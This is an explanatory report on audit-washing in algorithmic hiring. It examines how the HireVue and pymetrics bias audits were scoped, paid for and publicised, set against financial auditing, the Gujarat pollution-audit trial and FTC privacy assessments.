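# Audit-washing: whether technical audits legitimize disputed AI systems

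## What an algorithmic audit is and what the critics object to

An algorithmic audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations and is meant to hold someone accountable for that system. The system may rank job applicants, match a face in a photograph to a name, or flag a welfare claim as suspicious. The expectations may come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own promises. Some organisations commission audits voluntarily, and some laws now require them. Critics object that a weak audit can itself do harm. They call it audit-washing when an inadequate audit is used to give false assurance about a system or to excuse its harms.

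The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think-tank paper by the legal scholar Ellen Goodman and the researcher Julia Tréhu, describes three methods that British regulators distinguish. A technical audit examines code and data, an empirical audit compares a system's inputs with its outputs, and a governance audit reviews the procedures around the system. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, find that people use the word for everything from journalists' probing of a live system to a company's private checks before launch. They want to narrow it so that an outside audit ends in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on, whereas an impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks. The distinction matters for audit-washing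 because a company can advertise a pass far more easily than a list of risks.

### Who conducts an audit

In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation and may be, for example, a journalist, a university researcher or a government inspector.

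Staff auditors can see the whole system before launch, when faults are still easy to fix, but nobody outside the company can check what they report. Outside auditors with no contract have less reason to hold back bad news, but often cannot see the code or data. Contractors get access, but their contract may bar them from disclosing their findings. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, such nondisclosure agreements can prevent anyone from comparing results across firms.

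Laws and companies do not keep to these labels. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly outside audits, which the same paper calls third-party. But the paper also quotes Deloitte, which wrote of "firms and their chosen auditors". By the definitions above, an auditor the platform chooses and hires is second-party.

Lam and colleagues instead count auditors as independent if they have no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the same client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. They also prefer that the auditee run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, because auditors who run the tests may not judge their own work objectively. They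 concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues are all affiliated with BABL AI, which performs such audits, so they have an interest in a definition that lets paid auditors count as independent. The comparison with accounting is still fair. Few investors dismiss a company's accounts because the company paid the auditor, but accountants work under rules about that payment that took most of a century to develop.

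Governments can also audit algorithms. In March 2022 the Dutch government released an audit of nine algorithms in use at its own agencies, which applied a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit. Three of the nine met the requirements. The auditors used documents, interviews and observation to examine how the software behaved and what officials did with each algorithm's output. The German Marshall Fund paper treats this as a useful model but cautions that private companies might not give an auditor as much access.

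### The arithmetic of a bias audit

Much of the dispute concerns the bias audit, which compares a system's results across demographic groups. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a screening program selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

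The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag the program. If the program had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978 by five federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives a similar example, in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 48% of Hispanic applicants. The ratio is 80%, so on those figures alone the rule indicates no adverse impact.

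The rule is a guideline. The 1979 document states that it is "not intended as a legal definition", and the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on AI hiring tools, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". It can mislead in both directions. In one of the 1979 examples, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 67%, well below the threshold, but four selections are too few to support any conclusion. In another, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, which gives a ratio of about 94%, above the threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The text of the rule in the EEOC's regulations (2024) allows for both exceptions.

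Sample size matters just as much when the impact ratio is exactly at the 0.8 threshold. If the screening program favoured neither sex, chance alone would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six with 100 applicants of each sex. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, that would happen less than one time in 100,000.

Even a well-supported disparity does not settle whether a selection procedure is legal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the employer may defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the remaining question is whether a comparably effective alternative would have excluded fewer people. Intentional discrimination is unlawful regardless of the ratio between groups' selection rates.

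The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and the Justice Department announced that they had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis in the Daily Report, predicts that employers would still face disparate-impact liability after the rescission. Anyone could also still calculate the ratio of one group's selection rate to another's.

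### Where the term "audit-washing" comes from

The term "audit washing" goes back at least to *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2022), the working-paper version of the think-tank paper. Goodman and Tréhu warned that without more precise requirements and more independent auditors, AI auditing risked becoming "AI audit washing". The term follows "greenwashing", in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability through cosmetic steps, and "ethics washing", in which it does the same with ethical principles. The journal version, *Algorithmic Auditing* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2023), dropped the phrase from its title.

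They wrote about audit-washing mostly as a risk. Computer Weekly was less careful, and its article *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* reported that companies were already using poor audits to mask problematic or illegal conduct. Their paper does offer some evidence that this happens, the best of it from privacy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that success in these assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance during a period in which courts had ruled against it several times. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals, which are much easier to meet than a standard set by someone else.

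The paper's longest corporate example fits the label "audit-washing" less well. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in July 2020, was scathing and described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook then promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. The audit was not specifically about algorithms, and it is not obvious that Facebook gained easy credibility by publishing an 89-page report so critical of itself. The auditors were capable and independent-minded, but nobody had the power to enforce their proposals.

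To tell a serious audit from a cosmetic one, the German Marshall Fund paper poses four questions:

- **Who** conducts the audit, with what qualifications, what access to data and what independence from the auditee?
- **What** does the audit examine: the code, the outputs, the people who act on them, and at which stage in the system's life?
- **Why** is the audit taking place, to check compliance with a particular law or to test some broader ethical commitment, and what follows if the system falls short?
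- **How** do the auditors proceed, by what methods and against what standard?

Under the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021, a bill proposed in Washington, DC, businesses would audit themselves each year and report to the attorney general. The audits would cover inputs and outputs but apparently not the staff who act on them. The audits' purpose is clear because civil rights law already defines discrimination, but the bill does not specify a method. Goodman and Tréhu do not dismiss the bill for relying on self-audits, which they think might be enough where the legal standard is clear.

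That judgement is typical of the paper, which argues for better audits, not fewer. It welcomes the growth of the field and expresses the hope that algorithmic audits will do for technology what financial audits did for business. Financial auditing developed slowly. England first required financial audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no uniform standards or professional training. In the United States, independent auditing became an institution only after the crash of 1929, when Congress required public companies to publish audited statements. Congress tightened the rules after the Enron scandal and again after the financial crisis of 2008. The paper also warns of drawbacks to auditing, including the danger that the standard auditors measure becomes a ceiling, with no reward for companies that exceed it.

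### Three complaints

People who speak of audit-washing may have quite different objections in mind, and an auditor can meet one of them without touching the others.

One complaint is that audits are too narrow. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would, over a large enough pool, have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group, so it would pass a bias audit despite being useless to the employer. The Uniform Guidelines do not fix this, because they require evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job only when the procedure has an adverse impact. Auditors may also test a system in the laboratory without seeing how it performs in use, or read the code but ignore the managers who decided what it should optimise. Critics of the Digital Services Act, cited in the German Marshall Fund paper, objected that auditors would check whether a platform had assessed its own risks and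 acted consistently with its findings, but would not have to assess those risks themselves.

Critics also object when the auditor is not independent. The audited organization may choose and pay the auditor, set the scope and control what the public can read. These arrangements give an auditor who hopes for repeat business a reason to produce favourable findings, and give outsiders a reason to discount them, but they do not prove that the findings are wrong.

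Better standards could answer both complaints. A regulator could require evidence that a hiring tool predicts job performance, require tests of the tool under the conditions in which it is used, and appoint the auditor. Such rules are hard to write and harder to enforce, but if they worked, they would satisfy a critic who objected only to the scope or to the auditor.

The remaining complaint is that nobody should use the system, whatever the audit finds. The German Marshall Fund paper raises it briefly in a passage on the costs of auditing. Scholars, it reports, object that auditing a hiring algorithm tacitly accepts the tool's assumptions, which may be pseudo-scientific, and that audits may therefore legitimise tools that perhaps should not exist. The paper's four questions do not resolve this objection because they concern the audit rather than the tool.

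Defenders of auditing can reply that an audit's scope should be widened to include the decision to use the system at all. This answers some objections. If critics say that a personality game cannot predict who will do a job well, a study of the game's predictions can test that claim, so the dispute is about scope. But a wider scope does not answer people who would reject a system even if it worked perfectly, as some opponents of police facial recognition would. For them, a rigorous audit may be worse than a sloppy one, because a good result makes the system easier to buy and to defend. An auditor measures a system against a stated expectation. A legislature or a court has to decide whether the police should be able to identify everyone at a demonstration, because measurement cannot settle that question.

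All three complaints may now also apply to the safety evaluations that companies run before releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. The developer often does much of the testing itself and reports the results in a document called a system card.

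## HireVue, 2020–21: a narrow audit used in publicity

HireVue is a Utah company whose software large employers use to screen job applicants. The software records applicants answering set questions on video, then scores the answers. In 2019 some versions also scored applicants' facial movements, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company was judging applicants by their appearance with an opaque, proprietary algorithm. That year the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board resigned over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

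HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who criticized careless algorithmic decision-making in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. HireVue called ORCAA a third-party auditor, but by this report's definition the audit was second-party, because HireVue chose and paid ORCAA.

### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product: pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, including those recruited on college campuses. Applicants answer questions on a webcam and play short psychometric games. The software scores them on eight competencies, among them communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer then ranks them, interviews those at the top in person, rejects those at the bottom and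 sends the rest to a human reviewer.

ORCAA described the audit as "an extended conversation" in four steps:

1. **Preparation.** ORCAA and HireVue defined the use case, and ORCAA read HireVue's documentation.
2. **Interviews.** ORCAA asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. They included HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.
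3. **The "ethical matrix".** ORCAA set out these people and their concerns on a grid and discussed with HireVue which concerns would be dealbreakers.
4. **Remedies.** ORCAA met HireVue's experts, reviewed how they built and tested their models, and drew up a list of tasks for each priority concern.

ORCAA did not run its own tests on the software. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reported that the auditors had not looked at the code or the training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affects people.

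ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It wrote that the audit was not comprehensive and left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds for a particular client to predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which remedies the company had carried out.

The audit's omission of custom assessments matters because a model trained on managers' performance reviews can learn the managers' prejudices. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told the Society for Human Resource Management, a trade body, that there were thousands of customised models (*HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*).

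### HireVue's rule for releasing an assessment

Before the audit, HireVue already tested its assessments for adverse impact by gender, age, race and ethnicity. Its rule combines two kinds of evidence.

One is the size of the gap, measured by the impact ratio of the lowest-passing group. A ratio above 0.8 counts as no evidence of a practically significant gap if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A ratio below 0.8 is inconclusive if the sample is small, or if the shortfall is slight and two other measures of the gap are reassuring. Any other ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

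The other is statistical significance. HireVue calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, and treats a result below 5% as significant.

HireVue will not release an assessment that shows a gap that is both practically and statistically significant. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue recommends that employers not use the assessment to reject people, and it monitors the model, adjusts it or collects more data. The rates in the last row below are ORCAA's example, and the other figures are invented to show how the rule works.

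| Passing rates | People in each group | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 200 | 0.75 | 0.3% | No release |
| 60% and 45% | 40 | 0.75 | 18% | Release, with advice not to reject people on the score |
| 60% and 50% | 1,000 | 0.83 | below 0.1% | Release, with the same advice |
| 75% and 70% | 200 | 0.93 | 26% | Release |

In the third row, HireVue's rule is stricter than the four-fifths rule, which would not flag the assessment. The second row is less reassuring, because a model with a large, real gap can pass when the sample is small. In both rows, HireVue only gives advice, and the employer decides whether to follow it.

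### What the scores predict

ORCAA considered validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to, only where it was relevant to fairness. It checked whether the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have got on psychometric tests, and concluded that they did. It did not check whether high scorers later did the job well. If reviewers mistake confidence for adaptability, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce that error.

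In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) identify this gap in bias audits of hiring software generally, though they do not discuss HireVue. They argue that checking whether a tool works "as intended" is pointless if the intention rests on a false claim about people. Their example is software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is trustworthy. An auditor could balance the training data and equalise the scores across groups without asking whether a face reveals trustworthiness.

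ORCAA's comments on facial analysis were narrow. It recorded concerns that the feature might make candidates uncomfortable and that the software might flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others. It did not discuss whether facial movements are evidence of competence.

To prevent such omissions, Sloane and colleagues want auditors to record a tool's goal, data, function and assumptions, and to trace where the assumptions came from. Auditors can use this history to identify which assumption most needs testing, but not to judge whether the tool works, since a test based on a disreputable theory may still predict something.

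HireVue has a partial answer, because it commissioned a second audit on this subject. Richard Landers, an industrial-organisational psychologist, conducted the audit, and HireVue (2021) published his summary, dated October 2020. He started from 18 hours of meetings and document review. HireVue's evidence included 20 studies with a combined sample of 83,569, in which scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover. A correlation of that size means the scores account for about 22% of the variation in the outcomes, which would make the software useful to an employer.

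Landers could not check much of this because HireVue had labelled the outcomes without describing them in enough depth. In another study, average sales at a cosmetics retailer rose after it adopted the software, but the researchers had not controlled for a strengthening economy. Landers also found that the human raters whose scores the models are trained to predict agreed with one another less than is desirable, though he acknowledged that the statistics might not be comparable with those in the literature. The personality scale for emotional stability seemed to measure extraversion. He still concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and that no weakness critically undermined its approach.

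So the objection holds against ORCAA's audit but is weaker against the two audits together, because the other audit did examine whether the scores predict job performance. Its finding was favourable but depended on studies that HireVue supplied.

### The short answers

One episode in ORCAA's report shows how a company can close a gap between groups without clearly helping anyone. HireVue's software sent video responses with too little content to score, such as very short clips or ones with an inaudible voice, to a human reviewer. HireVue had introduced this step, which affected about 5% of videos, because it worried that an algorithm might score such answers unfairly for some groups.

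During the audit, HireVue found that referral rates differed between ethnic groups. A main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates were more likely to give. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring and then had the algorithm score them, after which the gap in referrals closed.

Letting the algorithm handle these answers may not have helped minority candidates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 minority candidates and 20 of 1,000 white candidates give such answers. The referral rates from this cause are 5% and 2%, and both drop to zero once the algorithm takes over. If the algorithm advances as many candidates as the reviewers would have, there is no loss. But if reviewers would have advanced ten of the 50 minority candidates and the algorithm advances none, those ten lose their chance even though the measured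 gap has disappeared. HireVue's release rule would barely reflect the loss, because ten people in 1,000 change a passing rate by one percentage point.

ORCAA did not report passing rates from before and after the change, so either could have happened. ORCAA itself said it was unclear whether referral to a human would help or hurt candidates with head coverings. HireVue was also considering a more direct remedy, which was to have the software ask, "Could you say more?"

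### The press statement

HireVue publicised the audit on 12 January 2021 in a press statement that quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ones it had audited. With the company's name in brackets, the sentence reads as if it covers everything HireVue sells. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a blog post published the same day, put the name inside the quotation without brackets.

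The statement did say that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases are more instructive. Auditing a hard case is a sensible way to find problems, but the results are a poor basis for claims about other products.

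Anyone who wanted to compare the statement with the report had to accept HireVue's terms first. Alex Engler (2021) wrote in Fast Company that anyone downloading the report had to promise not to share it in any way, which ruled out quoting the relevant passages. The report is eight pages long and contains no code or applicant data, so it is hard to see what trade secret the terms protected.

HireVue also used the statement to announce the end of facial analysis. It said it had made this decision "independently", a claim supported by SHRM's report that HireVue discontinued the feature in March 2020, the month before the audit began. But the change applied only to new assessments. HireVue was removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for annual review, so some applicants were still subject to it in 2021.

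In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), Zuloaga said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. In 2019, according to VentureBeat, a HireVue executive had said that 10% to 30% of a competency score could be tied to facial analysis. Both figures could be right if, as Zuloaga said, people's words and faces often convey the same thing, because a facial feature can then count toward a score and still add almost nothing to what the words already predict. HireVue later stopped analysing vocal tone too, and its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes software that scores only the words.

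### The charge and the replies

Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of being more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection". In a longer paper for the Brookings Institution, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he called it "a highly limited audit" and suggested that under clear standards it might count only as a case study. Some people in the auditing business were also critical. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral". Ryan Carrier, whose organisation certifies AI auditors, called such reports "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

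Parker denied that HireVue had mischaracterised the results. The company pointed out that it had made the report available and named the use case in its statement. Zuloaga added that HireVue had been open to a broader audit, that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most HireVue candidates experience. This is a fair defence of the scope, but it does not explain why HireVue called the case representative when its auditor had declined to. O'Neil said she could not comment.

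ORCAA's own wording made it easier for HireVue to use the audit as publicity. ORCAA closed its report by praising HireVue for volunteering to be audited, which it took as evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias".

The audit did lead to some changes. ORCAA's tables list 20 remedial steps. HireVue had taken or begun six before the audit and had completed four since, while five more were in progress and five were only planned. The four completed steps were the new treatment of short answers, scoring that depended less on exact wording, clearer instructions for candidates, and free practice accounts for students, including those at historically Black colleges. HireVue was also studying whether accents affected scores. These improvements are modest, and some might have happened without an auditor, but Engler acknowledged that the audit could have helped HireVue and had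 created slightly more transparency than a purely private review.

Kahn was more generous, calling HireVue a pioneer that other businesses should follow. Few companies had volunteered for anything similar. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, ending its "plausible deniability". Harsh coverage of the few companies that do publish an audit gives those lawyers another argument against audits. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that the complaints about HireVue's publicity reflected the lack of legal requirements. He proposed requiring companies to disclose audit reports, as listed companies disclose financial statements.

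## pymetrics, 2021: when the audited company pays for the audit

Like HireVue, pymetrics sells software that screens job applicants. Applicants play twelve short online games adapted from psychological experiments, and the software scores them on how closely their play resembles that of the employer's successful staff. In summer 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University audited the software, and pymetrics paid the university for the work. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the company had passed. The auditors had read the source code and tried to break the product, but ORCAA did neither at HireVue.

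### What the auditors agreed to ask

To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics has 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers play the games. It trains the model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of past players. It then tests the model on another set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and ethnicity. The company promised to release a model only if the lowest-passing group had an impact ratio above 0.8 on this set, both when the top half of scores passed and when only the top 30% did.

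The auditors investigated whether pymetrics kept this promise. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Can a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying corrupt data?
4. Do safeguards catch errors or misconduct by the company's own data scientists?
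5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the tests misleading?

They also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or of the demographic categories, and not to test combinations of those categories, such as Black women. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in such combinations but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators do not recognise.

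The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. Christo Wilson, the computer scientist who led the audit, told HR Brew, "I'm not a cognitive scientist." That is a good reason for him not to judge the games, but the audit still had the same gap as ORCAA's. Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, said in 2022 that a validation study was under review for publication.

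### What they tested and found

The company gave the auditors eight notebooks, documents in which data scientists write and run code. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects. The auditors spent most of their time on one project for which they also had the data. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided and assumed that the company had given them the code it actually used. After finishing their analysis, they watched an employee train and release a model, and the process matched what they had studied.

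The code calculated the impact ratios correctly. The models did not use demographic data or obvious substitutes for it, such as postcodes.

To test the defences against corrupt data, the auditors acted as a dishonest client and manipulated the sample of successful employees. A real client might submit staff from a single demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 employees. None of the auditors' attempts worked, because the software either found a model that passed the bias test or stopped.

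The human safeguards were weaker. The software did not stop a data scientist at pymetrics from uploading a model without running the bias test, and the system that ran the live models did not repeat the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by another data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable because two employees would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately.

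The auditors also found a possible problem with how pymetrics handles missing data. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players, which could misrepresent a group whose members play differently or skip more. Men and women differed on 19 or 30 of the 64 measures, depending on the statistical test, and missing data varied between ethnic groups. The auditors filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the bias test. The model still passed, even at a cut-off that admitted only the top 20%.

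The bias test used past players who had volunteered their demographic details, and the auditors could not establish that these people resembled the applicants for any particular job. The company had studied the question itself and found nothing alarming. It also told the auditors that it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

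### Payment, access and authorship

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues expected the payment to raise doubts about their objectivity. They accepted it as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, describes the payments as "up-front" in its summary but as installments over the summer in its body. Installments give a client slightly more leverage, but the contract did not tie these to performance.

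Other terms gave the auditors unusual freedom. Their nondisclosure agreement covered only code, data and internal manuals. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not tell the company which tests they would run. Wilson released the contract, the budget, the work plan and the report, with one technical section redacted, on the web page *Algorithm Audits*. The page also includes Wilson's promise not to work for a competitor of pymetrics, which protected the company's secrets but did not make the audit more independent.

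Wilson and colleagues defended taking money by arguing that few people could afford to conduct audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective. They also thought it exploitative to have graduate students do such work for nothing. They justified cooperating with a company at all on the grounds that a contract let them read the code and training data without exposing trade secrets to competitors.

A company could, however, grant the same access to auditors paid by somebody else. According to the page of documents, access depended on the non-compete promise. The auditors mentioned government and foundation grants as neutral sources of money but treated them as scarce.

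The authorship of the conference paper is harder to defend. Four Northeastern researchers alone wrote the report to the company, but the paper has eight authors, four of them pymetrics employees. Polli is listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. According to a footnote, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the methods or results. But the discussion recommends this kind of audit to other companies, and pymetrics employees helped write it when their own company had just passed one.

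### The objection to "third-party"

Pymetrics marketed the study as a peer-reviewed third-party audit. In response, many researchers associated with the conference that published it, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), signed an open letter of protest. They objected that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were among the authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, describes the letter and classes the audit as second-party.

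*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) criticizes the audit at length. In December 2021, the three critics had signed a letter to the conference's executive committee, possibly the one mentioned earlier, complaining about audits that the audited firm sponsored and co-wrote. They pointed out that Wilson sat on that committee when the conference accepted the audit paper. They also objected to the company's description of its product as "independently audited", citing a company post dated May 2020. If the date is right, pymetrics was promoting the audit before the auditors had any results. The critics disclosed a social relationship with the founder of a company they described as a competitor of pymetrics.

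By the definitions used here, the audit was second-party, because pymetrics had a contract with the auditors. But *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems in many industries, uses "third party" for ostensibly independent auditors engaged for the purpose and "external" for those with no contractual ties. By those definitions, pymetrics could call the audit third-party but not external, though it used both words. Raji is also an author of the paper that supplies the definitions used here, which appeared the same year. An employer reading the company's website could not be expected to know these distinctions, and "an audit we paid for" would have been clearer.

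Young and colleagues make a stronger argument about funding than about labels. They cite reviews of medical research in which company-sponsored trials were more likely to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods were rigorous. Sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask, how they interpret the answers and what they publish. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the pymetrics paper if the findings had contradicted the company. The contract let the auditors publish unfavourable findings, but pymetrics passed, so that right was never tested.

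### How the models treated real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined the models' recommendations about real applicants, which the audit had excluded. It used the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022.

When they pooled all the applications, they found that the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looked much as the company had promised. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and pooling can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. One model recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants, and the other does the reverse. The pooled ratio is 1, but the ratio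 for each job is 0.67, against Black applicants for the first job and white applicants for the second.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed positions one at a time and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), after correcting for the number of tests. Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the share of positions with adverse impact was 5.3%. If both groups had been recommended for the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone through.

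These figures do not prove the Northeastern auditors wrong, because the auditors had checked that models passed a test before release, on a sample of past players, and had warned that the sample might not resemble real applicants. The figures may also include models that pymetrics later replaced. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the rule does not apply. Still, an employer who read that pymetrics had passed an independent audit would probably have assumed that its own applicants' results met the four-fifths rule, which was false for some employers.

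The gap came from the agreement on scope, not the payment, since unpaid auditors who accepted the same exclusions would have missed the same thing. The later study had better terms. The company could ask for the removal of confidential information during a 30-day review, but it could not edit or veto the research. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, and that the researchers worried their findings might discourage other vendors from sharing data.

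### The Gujarat experiment

No one repeated the pymetrics audit with auditors the company had not chosen or paid, so the case does not show whether payment affected the result. The best evidence on that question comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

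The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants by lot.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- **Back-checks.** Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

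Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

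Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so regulators cannot tell from the trial how much each reform contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, for instance, if auditors could still save money by inventing readings.

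Neither the HireVue audit nor the pymetrics audit used any of the three reforms. The Northeastern team received full payment before delivering its audit, so it could not lose the fee by displeasing pymetrics, but pymetrics still selected the auditors. Outside evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access, even if they do not take the developers' money.

The reforms would suit some AI audits better than others. Back-checks could work for a bias audit, since anyone with the same data can recalculate an impact ratio. But the reforms would not have widened the scope of the pymetrics audit. A randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and bound by the same exclusions, would have checked the same code and reached the same verdict. In Gujarat, the plants could corrupt the readings but not choose what was tested, because auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and a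 legal limit for each.

Raji and colleagues consider payment alongside who picks the audit's target and scope, what access and legal protection auditors receive, what standards and qualifications they must meet, and what happens after the audit. Nearly all the systems they surveyed had specific standards, and all gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas AI auditors had no guaranteed access. In some systems, the audited party paid for the audit. Private auditors inspect children's toys, for example, while public agencies inspect nursing homes.

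### Privacy assessments for the Federal Trade Commission

The privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires in its settlements resemble Gujarat's old system, because the company being assessed usually hires the assessor. Google received its clean assessment during a run of adverse court rulings under a 2011 settlement over Buzz, its short-lived social network. The settlement required an assessment every two years for 20 years. In 2012, the year of the first assessment, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

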